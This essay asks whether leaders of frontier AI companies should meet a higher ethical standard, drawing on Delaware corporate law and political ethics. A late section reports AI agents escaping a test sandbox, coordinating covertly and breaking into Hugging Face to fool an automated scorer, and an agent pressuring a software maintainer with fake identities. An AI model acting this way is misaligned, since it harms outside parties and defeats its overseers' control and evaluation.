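# Should leaders of companies building potentially dangerous AI meet a higher ethical standard, and how could one be set?

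## The companies, their leaders and the duties every executive already has

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are few of them, and in each one a chief executive or founder has a large say over what the company builds and when the public can use it. Several of these executives have said that the technology could do harm on a very large scale. Should they therefore meet a higher standard? A higher standard here means an ethical requirement stricter than the one on executives in general, whether in its duties, the excuses it allows, its scrutiny or its penalties. The natural baseline is what anyone who runs an American company already owes, and to whom.

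### Five developers and the people who run them

As of December 2026, five American companies form the core of the group. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its first public sale of shares. Elon Musk controls xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, as the Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and runs it. At Google, Sundar Pichai became chief executive in 2015, and Demis Hassabis took charge of the merged AI laboratory, Google DeepMind,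 in 2023. Chinese developers, who work under a different legal system, compete with all five.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Their influence shows most in decisions about what to train, when to release it and what to tell outsiders. OpenAI, for example, said that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". It also said it will publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress. NDTV Profit reported that, according to OpenAI, the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman maintained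 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. This commitment presupposes that he has a good deal of discretion, though how far a board can overrule a chief executive varies from company to company.

The leaders say openly that AI could be dangerous. "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," Altman wrote on November 30. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in September he had named two ways AI progress could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reported that Anthropic told prospective investors AI could lead to new bioweapons and evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Neither company concludes that it should stop. Altman and Brockman,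 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Company law in the United States is state law, and most large companies incorporate in Delaware. SpaceX is an exception, because Musk moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. A Delaware company has directors, who sit on the board and choose the chief executive, and officers, who manage the company from day to day. The chief executive is an officer and usually also a director. Directors and officers both have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company.

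The duty of care requires directors to gather and consider the important facts they can reasonably get before they act, though Delaware judges find a breach only when the carelessness is gross. The duty of loyalty forbids directors and officers to favour themselves over the company. It also requires good faith, which rules out knowingly causing the company to break the law, even when that would be profitable. The usual warning sign of disloyalty is a conflict of interest, a private interest that could bias a decision made on behalf of others.

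Judges are deliberately lenient in enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess informed, good-faith business decisions made without a conflict of interest. The law firm Cooley calls this a "long-standing principle" of the Delaware courts in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A terrible outcome does not by itself show a breach. The reasoning is that stockholders want managers to take risks, and that a judge who already knows how a decision turned out is badly placed to say whether it was reasonable when it was made. Many company charters also include a clause that spares directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but Delaware does not allow such a clause to excuse disloyalty.

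James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, over whose interests directors must serve. He argued that most investors hold shares in many companies, so directors who let one company damage the wider economy cost their own stockholders money elsewhere. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim Based On Diversified Investor Model* calls this the "single-firm model".

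Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this leaves a conscientious board. Meta's lawyers had argued that directors may consider people other than stockholders but don't have to, according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. Cooley takes the narrower view that directors of a conventional corporation may weigh other groups' interests only as far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. In practice the two readings differ less than they seem to, because a board that wants to hold back a dangerous product can nearly always cite the financial risk from lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. But under either reading, nobody can compel the board to hold the product back for the sake of people who aren't stockholders.

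### The duty to oversee

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but plenty of corporate harm occurs without one, because a warning never reached the company's leaders or they ignored it. The Court of Chancery addressed this in its 1996 *Caremark* decision. According to Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision*, directors must set up a working system of reports and controls and monitor it so that the board deals with "red flags" of possible misconduct.

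In January 2023 Laster extended the duty to officers in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Stockholders had alleged that the chain's global chief people officer ignored signs of sexual harassment at the company. A board can't respond to problems it doesn't know about, and it learns about most of them from managers. Officers must therefore make a good-faith effort to build information systems within their own areas, and either deal with red flags or report them upward, according to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*. A chief executive's area is the whole company. If a developer's safety team finds that a new model gives real help with making a pathogen, an executive who neither acts on the finding nor reports it is at legal risk. This is about as close as existing corporate law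 comes to a duty of candour, meaning a duty to tell those who oversee you what they need to know, even if they have not asked.

This duty is hard to enforce, though. A plaintiff must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. The suit is also normally derivative, which means that a stockholder brings it on the company's behalf and must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The court dismissed the McDonald's case for failing this requirement on March 1, 2023, five weeks after the ruling that made it famous (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023), so no trial tested the allegations.

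In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring unlawful conduct. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Under these rulings, an AI developer's directors would probably be more exposed to liability if they never received reports on dangerous capabilities than if they read the reports and took the risk anyway.

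### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that seems designed for this problem. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

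The wording of the statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, is considerably weaker than this description suggests. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, though in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At the $852 billion valuation that the Los Angeles Times gave for OpenAI in May 2026, when it was still private, 2% came to about $17 billion. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

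Section 365(b) also contains a safe harbour, under which a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Court of Chancery first applied these words to benefit-corporation directors on July 29, 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and had accepted a rescue loan that its lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee that approved the deal. When a conventional company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot apply to directors who must by statute balance three interests, and he dismissed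 the claims.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that boards which act in an informed and disinterested way, with a rational purpose, should have "significant protection and flexibility". The three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that helped Anthropic design its governance. Cooley is more guarded. It attributes the committee's win to the plaintiffs having attacked only the search for a better price, without claiming that the committee had neglected the other interests, so a better-drafted complaint might go further.

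The benefit corporation form does let a cautious board act cautiously. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with the sale of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, their duties would have obliged them to take his very high offer. Directors of a benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

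### Fraud and securities law

Fraud law also applies to every executive, though it governs truthfulness far more than prudence. Lying to investors to get their money is illegal whether the company is private or listed. Once a company sells shares to the public, its directors and the officers who sign the registration statement can be liable for important falsehoods in it, and for omissions that make it misleading. But the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone, without a half-truth, does not violate the part of the main securities-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. So a chief executive who tells investors that testing found nothing serious, knowing otherwise, risks liability, while one who avoids the subject often does not, unless some specific rule requires disclosure. Liability for the registration statement gives companies a reason to be frank in a prospectus. Anthropic's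 warning about bioweapons informs buyers, and it also makes it harder for them to complain later.

### A risky release, step by step

Suppose the chief executive of a Delaware benefit corporation wants to release a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Releasing it would earn the company $10 billion (all figures here are invented). Her safety team estimates a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down hospitals and banks, which would cost outsiders $2 trillion. The company could pay at most $100 billion in compensation before going bankrupt.

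This is a bad bet for the world as a whole, because the expected harm is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is twice the $10 billion gain. But the stockholders' expected loss is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so they can expect to come out at least $9 billion ahead.

She takes it to the board and hides nothing. The directors read the test results, hear the head of safety argue against release, discuss delay, and record how they weighed the stockholders, the people at risk and the company's public purpose. None of them has a side deal, and although all of them own shares, under section 365(c) owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in the balancing decision. They vote to release with some added safeguards, breaking no law, and the attack happens.

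A stockholder with a large enough stake sues. The minutes show that the directors' decision was informed, and it was also disinterested, so the stockholder must argue that no person of sound judgment could have approved it. The directors will answer that a rival was weeks from releasing something similar and that defenders needed the tool as well. A judge may find this unpersuasive and still dismiss the case, because the test is whether the choice was beyond all reason. An oversight claim fails too, since the reporting system worked and the board responded to it. A fraud claim fails if the company had told its investors about the risk.

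The business judgment rule leads to much the same result in a conventional corporation, with even less need to discuss the hospitals. These conclusions are only probable. The MPower case was about a loan, and a court faced with mass casualties might look harder at what a person of sound judgment would approve, particularly if the safety team's estimate had been 30%. The safe harbour also mentions only directors, so the chief executive would have to rely on the ordinary rules for what she did as an officer.

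She would lose this protection if some of the facts were different. If she had hidden the head of safety's objection from the board, the directors would have decided on a false picture, and she would face a claim for disloyalty. A hidden stake in a company that profits from the launch would be a conflict of interest. Ignoring reports of the first attacks could amount to bad faith. In these variations, the law punishes concealment, self-dealing and wilful neglect, but not an honest decision to put other people at great risk. The same rules would also have protected her and the directors if the board had refused to release the model.

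The hospitals can still sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. Fortune reported in June 2026 that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Those claims are unproven. Such suits seek compensation after the harm, and in the example the company's assets cover only a twentieth of it. Corporate law gives the hospitals no claim against the directors for how they weighed the decision.

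Anthropic concedes the general point in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of its governance. It says that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders", and that benefit-corporation status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone else. It adds that corporate governance serves the public less well the more harm a company can do to people who never dealt with it, and that AI may do such harm on an unprecedented scale. Executives owe their duties of care, loyalty and oversight mainly to the company and its owners, so those duties don't settle what the chief executive in the example owed the hospitals' patients before she asked her board to vote.

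## What a higher standard would cover

A higher standard could be stricter than existing law in four ways. The chief executive in that example could have more duties, have fewer valid excuses, face action on weaker evidence, or receive heavier punishment for proven misconduct. A call to hold AI leaders to "higher standards" might mean any of these, and each suits a different kind of misconduct.

### Duties, excuses, evidence and penalties

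Public office is the closest model, because officials already live under stricter rules than most executives. In *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, a 1991 speech to government ethics officers, the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2015) described people of spotless reputation in business who get into trouble in Washington because "government ethics requires more, or at least something different". They have to fill in financial disclosure forms, and after they leave they face limits on dealing with their old agency. Returning a favour or preferring a friend, which people often admire in private life, may break the rules in government. The head of a frontier AI developer might likewise take on additional duties, such as reporting dangerous test results to a regulator or weighing the safety of people who own no shares.

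Refusing an excuse changes who has to answer for a failure, without adding a duty. In a book reviewed in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), Thompson holds officials responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without their act or omission, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Because this causal test is easy to meet, it rules out most of the usual excuses, including the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to a decision that each can blame the rest.

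Thompson is more willing to accept the excuse "It's not my job," and does in most cases, but he thinks exceptional circumstances can oblige an official to do more. George Ball, who opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration, gave this excuse for not resigning because his formal post concerned Western Europe, but he was also Johnson's special adviser on the war. Officials also remain responsible for what they did in earlier posts. Thompson doesn't blame Abe Beame for the harsh measures he had to take as mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis, but does blame him for the accounting practices behind the crisis, which dated from his years as the city's controller and budget director. By the same reasoning, a founder who abolished a safety check could not later plead that nobody had warned him.

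Acting on weaker evidence has a precedent in what government ethics officers call the appearance standard. Because citizens can't see whether a gift influenced an official, Thompson argues that they may act as though it did if such gifts have tended to corrupt people in the past. During the Senate's inquiry into five senators who had helped the banker Charles Keating, Alan Cranston objected that only he could judge his conduct, because he was there. Thompson thinks that attitude has no place in a democracy. He answers the complaint that appearances are subjective by saying that the standard draws on observed patterns, such as what tends to follow when officials accept free flights. This reply is weaker for AI executives, because there have been so few of them that the patterns would have to come from other industries.

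A higher standard could mean heavier penalties for the same offences, on the same proof, such as dismissal or a lifetime ban from the industry instead of a lost bonus. Heavier penalties conflict with a lower bar for evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *F* the harm of acting against an innocent leader, and *M* the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. Acting does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%. A heavier penalty raises *F*, and therefore the proof required. An outside review does little harm to an innocent person, so suspicion can be enough to start one, whereas a lifetime ban needs something close to certainty. Fairness to the accused may require more proof than this calculation does.

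### Five things to judge

A standard for leaders also needs to distinguish competence, safety practice and personal ethics. Suppose a company releases a model with a dangerous ability. If the chief executive misread the test results because she doesn't understand the tests, she lacks competence. If the company ran too few tests, its safety practice is poor. If she knew about the ability and told the board that the tests had found nothing, the failing is one of personal ethics. These failings can occur separately, since an honest person may still run a careless company, but they overlap in negligence. Dobel reports that Thompson would use categories from criminal negligence to judge officials. On that approach, a leader who deliberately avoided learning about the ability has done something worse than make a mistake.

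Within personal ethics, five things are plausible candidates.

| What to judge | Meaning | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Telling overseers what they need to know, asked or not | Minutes and messages, set beside the test results the executive had at the time |
| Conflicts of interest | Private interests that could bias a decision | Registers of investments, contracts with relatives, side agreements |
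| Willingness to be overruled | Accepting a refusal from people entitled to give one, and leaving them able to give it | What the leader did after earlier refusals; who holds the votes; what became of directors and staff who objected |
| Private conduct | Behaviour in relationships and dealings outside the job | Admissions, complaints, the findings of an investigation |
| Moral views about humanity's future | Beliefs about which outcomes would be good, including whether humans should survive and stay in control | Writings, interviews, sworn testimony |

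Conflicts of interest are the easiest to document. Thompson argues that rules against private gain exist to keep an official's mind on the merits of a decision and to let everyone else trust that it is there, not because private gain is bad in itself. His example is Charles Wilson of General Motors, who did not want to sell his shares in the company when he became Secretary of Defense. Wilson told senators he had thought that "what was good for our country was good for General Motors", and vice versa. They made him sell anyway. He was probably sincere, but a person who sincerely believes that two interests coincide will not notice when they conflict. An AI executive who is convinced that humanity is safest if his own company develops the technology first has the same problem, even if he owns no shares.

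Willingness to be overruled is harder to assess, since a leader whom nobody has ever refused has no record of accepting or resisting a refusal. The company's formal arrangements give some indication. For example, a promise to obey the board gives little assurance when it comes from someone with founder control, meaning voting rights or influence that let a founder keep the post against the wishes of the board or other owners.

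Four invented chief executives show how the criteria and the forms of strictness fit together. Ames falsely tells her board that the company's lawyers have waived a safety review of a new model. Boyd hides an affair with an executive at one of his company's largest customers. Cole tells her board the truth about everything, then releases a model that she believes has a small chance of causing a disaster for other people. Dunn runs a careful company and has told friends that he would welcome AI replacing humanity.

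### A false statement and a hidden affair

A higher standard would not need a new duty to cover an officer who misleads her board about a safety review, because she already risks a claim for disloyalty under Delaware law. But if the model turns out to be harmless and the company loses nothing, an ordinary board might only give her a warning. A higher standard would impose a heavier penalty for the lie whatever the outcome, because safety reviews are for cases where nobody yet knows what will happen.

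Ames may say that she misunderstood a hurried talk with the company's chief lawyer. If that is true, she did not lie, but with fewer accepted excuses she would still be responsible, since a chief executive can reasonably be asked to get the waiver of a safety review in writing. If the talk was a phone call that the two of them remember differently, the board may never be able to prove what was said. It could then use its lower standard of evidence to take a modest step, such as having the safety team report to it directly, which would do Ames very little harm if she were innocent. Boards do face disputes about candour. OpenAI's directors cited a lack of it when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned.

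Boyd's case starts with a presumption of privacy. In *The Personal Lives of Public Officials*, written for Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Judy Nadler and Miriam Schulman start from the principle that everyone, including public figures, is entitled to privacy, but they accept that running for office can make some private matters public. An affair also involves a spouse and a lover who hold no office and have not asked for attention. Whether a person who deceives a spouse is more likely to deceive a board is a disputed empirical question.

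The public may also gain from leaving leaders some privacy. In *The Political Privacy Dilemma*, John William Devine argues that citizens have an interest of their own in their leaders' privacy, because privacy supports political judgement. He therefore rejects the usual picture of a conflict between a politician's self-interest and the citizens' interest in knowing. His argument seems at least as true of someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model, who may need to voice doubts to a friend or see a psychiatrist without having it reported. Thompson (2004), in *Private Life and Public Office*, writes that the "preoccupation with private vice has become a public vice", because it takes up attention that ought to go to policy. If the AI industry's critics spent their time on its founders' marriages, the industry would face less scrutiny on safety.

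Three conditions can override the presumption. The first is coercion, whether the executive coerces somebody else or is exposed to it himself. Outsiders can use a secret to pressure the person who keeps it, a familiar worry in security clearances. The second is concealment, if the people who aren't told need the information to do their own jobs. The third is power over a subordinate, who may not feel free to refuse, and whose colleagues can't easily complain to the person responsible. These conditions fit the tests that Thompson proposed for officials, in Dobel's summary. Scrutiny is more legitimate when the office is higher, and when private behaviour has some causal or symbolic connection with its duties. Griffin Bell's membership of a discriminatory club, for example, was relevant because he was Attorney General. Thompson also thinks that people who make their private life part of their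 public image have opened it to inspection.

Boyd meets the condition of concealment because he negotiates with a company while sleeping with one of its executives, and his board doesn't know. The remedy is an additional duty to tell the board and hand the account to somebody else. A board that uses the appearance standard would not have to prove that he gave the customer a discount or early access to a model, because such circumstances tend to bias judgement. He owes this duty to the board, not the public. Thompson draws a similar line for career officials, whose private lives are generally a matter for their superiors. If Boyd's lover had worked somewhere that did no business with the company, the affair would have been a matter for the families. By the same reasoning, a leader's admitted affair with someone unconnected to the company would matter less than an unproven affair with a subordinate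 or another company's executive.

### An honest gamble

Cole is candid, has no conflict of interest and would have obeyed her board if it had told her not to release the system. Everyone agrees on the facts, so requiring less proof would make no difference, and heavier penalties would not apply because she has committed no offence. Releasing the system would be a breach only if she had a new duty towards the people she endangered. She would probably answer that weighing such risks is her job, that somebody has to do it, and that a rival would otherwise have released something worse.

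The argument for a higher standard appeals to role morality, the idea that a person's role changes what that person ought to do. Roles can impose duties, but people also claim that they grant permissions. A defence lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty, and a soldier may kill. If the role of chief executive grants similar permissions, the standard for AI leaders might in some respects be lower than the one for everybody else.

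The best-known discussion concerns politicians. Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a leader who has campaigned against torture and believes it is always wrong. He takes office during a colonial war and learns that a captured rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. He orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks this may be the right thing to do, but that the leader is still guilty of a moral crime. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes the common thread of the debate as the idea that "correct political action must sometimes conflict with profound moral norms".

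Walzer's argument depends on the difference between a justification and an excuse. Someone who offers a justification denies having done wrong, while someone who offers an excuse typically admits it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, so they would say the leader is justified if his act does that. They can add that it's useful for leaders to feel guilty, since guilt makes them slow to break good rules. Walzer replies that a leader who accepted this account would stop feeling guilty, because he would no longer believe he was guilty. In Walzer's view, the rule against torture still stands when a leader overrides it, and the leader owes something for overriding it.

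The problem of dirty hands may apply to executives as well as politicians. Walzer thinks it is sharpest in politics for three reasons: politicians claim to act for others while also serving themselves, they rule over people and take chances with their safety, and they use violence. Cole doesn't command a police force, but much of the rest describes her fairly well. Walzer also accepts that people can get their hands dirty in private life, and Leo Zaibert's *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (2023) argues for separating the problem from politics.

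Still, the comparison does not help Cole much. The bombs in Walzer's story were due to explode within a day. The danger she cites is a forecast about a competitor, and she stands to profit if people believe it. Walzer also expects the leader to face a penalty. He is suspicious of the "suffering servant", the statesman who does terrible things with a heavy heart, because such a man "himself fixes the price he pays". If an executive describes her sleepless nights, the people at risk have no way to check what she says. Walzer prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus, that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons should accept punishment, much like someone who breaks a law in protest. But he sees nobody with the authority to punish a politician in this way. A company's board can at least dismiss its chief executive, though someone would have to give it a reason to.

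Thompson answers Walzer, again in Dobel's account, that officials in a democracy act on behalf of citizens and together with others, so everyone shares the guilt and attention should move to compensating the victims. Dobel objects that this excuses leaders, particularly those who talked the public into consenting. It would excuse Cole with even less justification, since the public never chose her. Compensation also isn't enough when the damage is far more than the company can pay, as in the earlier example.

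Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is the most sceptical of the three. He argues that institutions and the roles they create ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong. He asks the reader to imagine Badland, where everyone cheats and poisons the neighbours for personal gain. In Roland, people cheat and poison their neighbours in the same ways, but each does it as the faithful agent of somebody else, and they are proud of their virtue. Their victims are no better off, and Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. On this view, an executive cannot justify taking a risk with other people's lives by saying that she owes it to the stockholders.

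Applbaum's real-life case is Charles-Henri Sanson, executioner of Paris under Louis XVI, who then served the revolutionary governments, beheading each defeated faction in turn. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* describe an argument between Sanson and a critic. Sanson says that justice needs someone who will carry out sentences without substituting his own opinion. The critic answers that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require any particular person to become an executioner. Likewise, even if somebody had to build potentially dangerous AI, it would not follow that Cole had to, and she can't treat the choices that come with the job as something that merely happened to her.

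Applbaum distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is often true but justifies little. "If I don't do it, someone else will do something worse" would justify a good deal, but he thinks it is false of the practices he examines. The directors in the earlier example had only the weaker claim, but Cole needs the stronger one. She would have to show that the rival was close, that its model would have been more dangerous than hers, and that her release made it less likely that the rival's would come out.

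Applbaum is more hopeful about an argument from fair play. People who willingly benefit from a competitive practice may have to accept its rougher tactics, under conditions that he thinks real businesses often fail to meet. This argument could allow Cole to bluff a competitor about a launch date, but it would not justify endangering hospital patients, who never agreed to compete. Applbaum asks whether one could give each person harmed a reason that they would accept if they were reasonable. Some dangerous products probably pass this test, such as a vaccine with rare side effects that protects the people who take it. Taking a 1% chance of closing hospitals so that the company can earn $10 billion almost certainly fails it.

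A chief executive's role permits her to favour her own customers, keep trade secrets and take risks with money that investors gave her for that purpose. It does not give her general permission to endanger outsiders, even where this is legal, because the law may be justified in allowing an act that is still wrong to do. Judges have good reasons not to second-guess business decisions, but those reasons don't show whether Cole's decision was right. Under a higher standard, she would owe a duty to outsiders, and neither "the board approved it" nor "a rival was coming" would be a complete answer.

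### A leader who would welcome replacement

Applbaum notes that his objections have no deep force if straightforward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, is correct. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, worries about people at AI companies who hold a view of that type. His essay is the fullest case for treating a leader's moral philosophy as a safety matter.

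Utilitarians count wellbeing impartially, so if AIs can be happy, their happiness counts as much as ours, and there could one day be enormously more of it. Hendrycks argues that some utilitarians would accept a risk of human extinction if guaranteeing our survival meant ruling out that future. He imagines a case in which the public votes to keep humans in control of society, and utilitarians at a company, who think locking in human rule would be disastrous, release AIs capable of overturning it. He therefore calls their influence an "insider threat". He thinks it may make sense for the US government to block that influence once AI can do more AI research and companies depend less on particular employees.

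Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who see more intelligent beings as humanity's rightful successors. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said of human extinction that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger, because they sound kind and there are more of them. He relies on one person's estimates, those of Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive. David Krueger, an AI researcher, also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

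The argument is weaker where it turns to actual leaders. Hendrycks points out that Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and is a founder of leading organisations in effective altruism, a movement Hendrycks calls utilitarian-aligned. These facts show only who knows whom, and Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of the people he names would endorse extinction for the sake of utilitarian values. His evidence is stronger for Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who has openly argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", but he says Adelstein works for a think tank, not an AI company.

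Utilitarianism also leads less directly to the danger than he suggests. A utilitarian has strong reasons to fear losing control of AI, because a system that escaped its makers would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and there is no reason to expect them to include anyone's happiness. Nobody knows whether AIs can be happy at all. Many people in effective altruism have spent years trying to prevent human extinction. If utilitarians can reach either conclusion, the label alone is poor evidence of what a chief executive will do.

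A more basic objection is that such a test judges belief instead of conduct. Dunn has broken no rule and deceived nobody, and a person can hold an alarming view for a lifetime without acting on it. The test would also be easy to cheat. Hendrycks himself expects accelerationists to keep quiet, and mentions an xAI employee who posted such opinions and then announced he was leaving the company. If honest answers end careers, the people who remain will be those who lie about their views or never state them, even though the standard puts candour first. And if a government did the testing, it would be deciding which moral theories a citizen may hold in an important job, and American courts would have good reason to stop it under the First Amendment.

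Even so, Dunn's opinion matters, just as an airline would be concerned about a pilot who thought crashes were for the best. What Dunn wants for the world could bias decisions he makes on behalf of people who want the opposite, much like a conflict of interest, though no money is involved. Boards know how to manage conflicts of interest without punishing anyone. Dunn could have a duty to answer truthfully when his directors ask whether he would accept humans losing control, and the company could require a second person to sign off on any decision to loosen the controls on its models. His stated view would be enough evidence to require that second signature, but not to dismiss him.

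Much then depends on whether the leader is willing to be overruled. In Hendrycks's story, the utilitarians cause harm by releasing the AIs after the public has voted against it. Releasing them for money would be just as wrong, and a board or regulator can forbid the release without asking what anyone believes.

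## The argument from the size of the risk

A board can only forbid a dangerous release if it knows that the release is dangerous, and it depends largely on the chief executive to find out. One argument for a higher standard starts from how great the danger could be:

1. Building and releasing frontier AI could do very large harm.
2. The greater the expected harm from an activity, meaning its probability multiplied by its size, the more care the people in charge owe to everyone it might hurt.
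3. Nobody can write rules in advance that fully specify this care, so much of it depends on the leader's discretion.
4. Therefore the honesty and prudence of these leaders matter more than those of most other executives.

### The July attack and the Astra rating

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these 198 tasks found flaws in the server from which they installed software. They used the server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data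 for other developers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, and they relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to sift the transcripts.

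Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, took a milder view and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but the argument doesn't depend on malice. An agent that damages a hospital's network while looking for test answers does as much harm as one directed to attack it. The incident mainly shows that a leading developer's controls can fail for days before the company understands what is happening. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because the agents did little lasting damage.

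Other developers have had similar failures. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* describes how Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations after an outside partner mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test sessions with models from both companies. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source program, using made-up online identities to pressure its maintainer.

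On September 1 OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-6 Astra, a Critical rating for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it built a complete attack that took control of a computer after the computer opened a web page.

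The rating measures what Astra can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. In a test that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further safeguards are meant to catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse. In simulations based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself and used them to clear its own product for release.

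### Forecasts and those who doubt them

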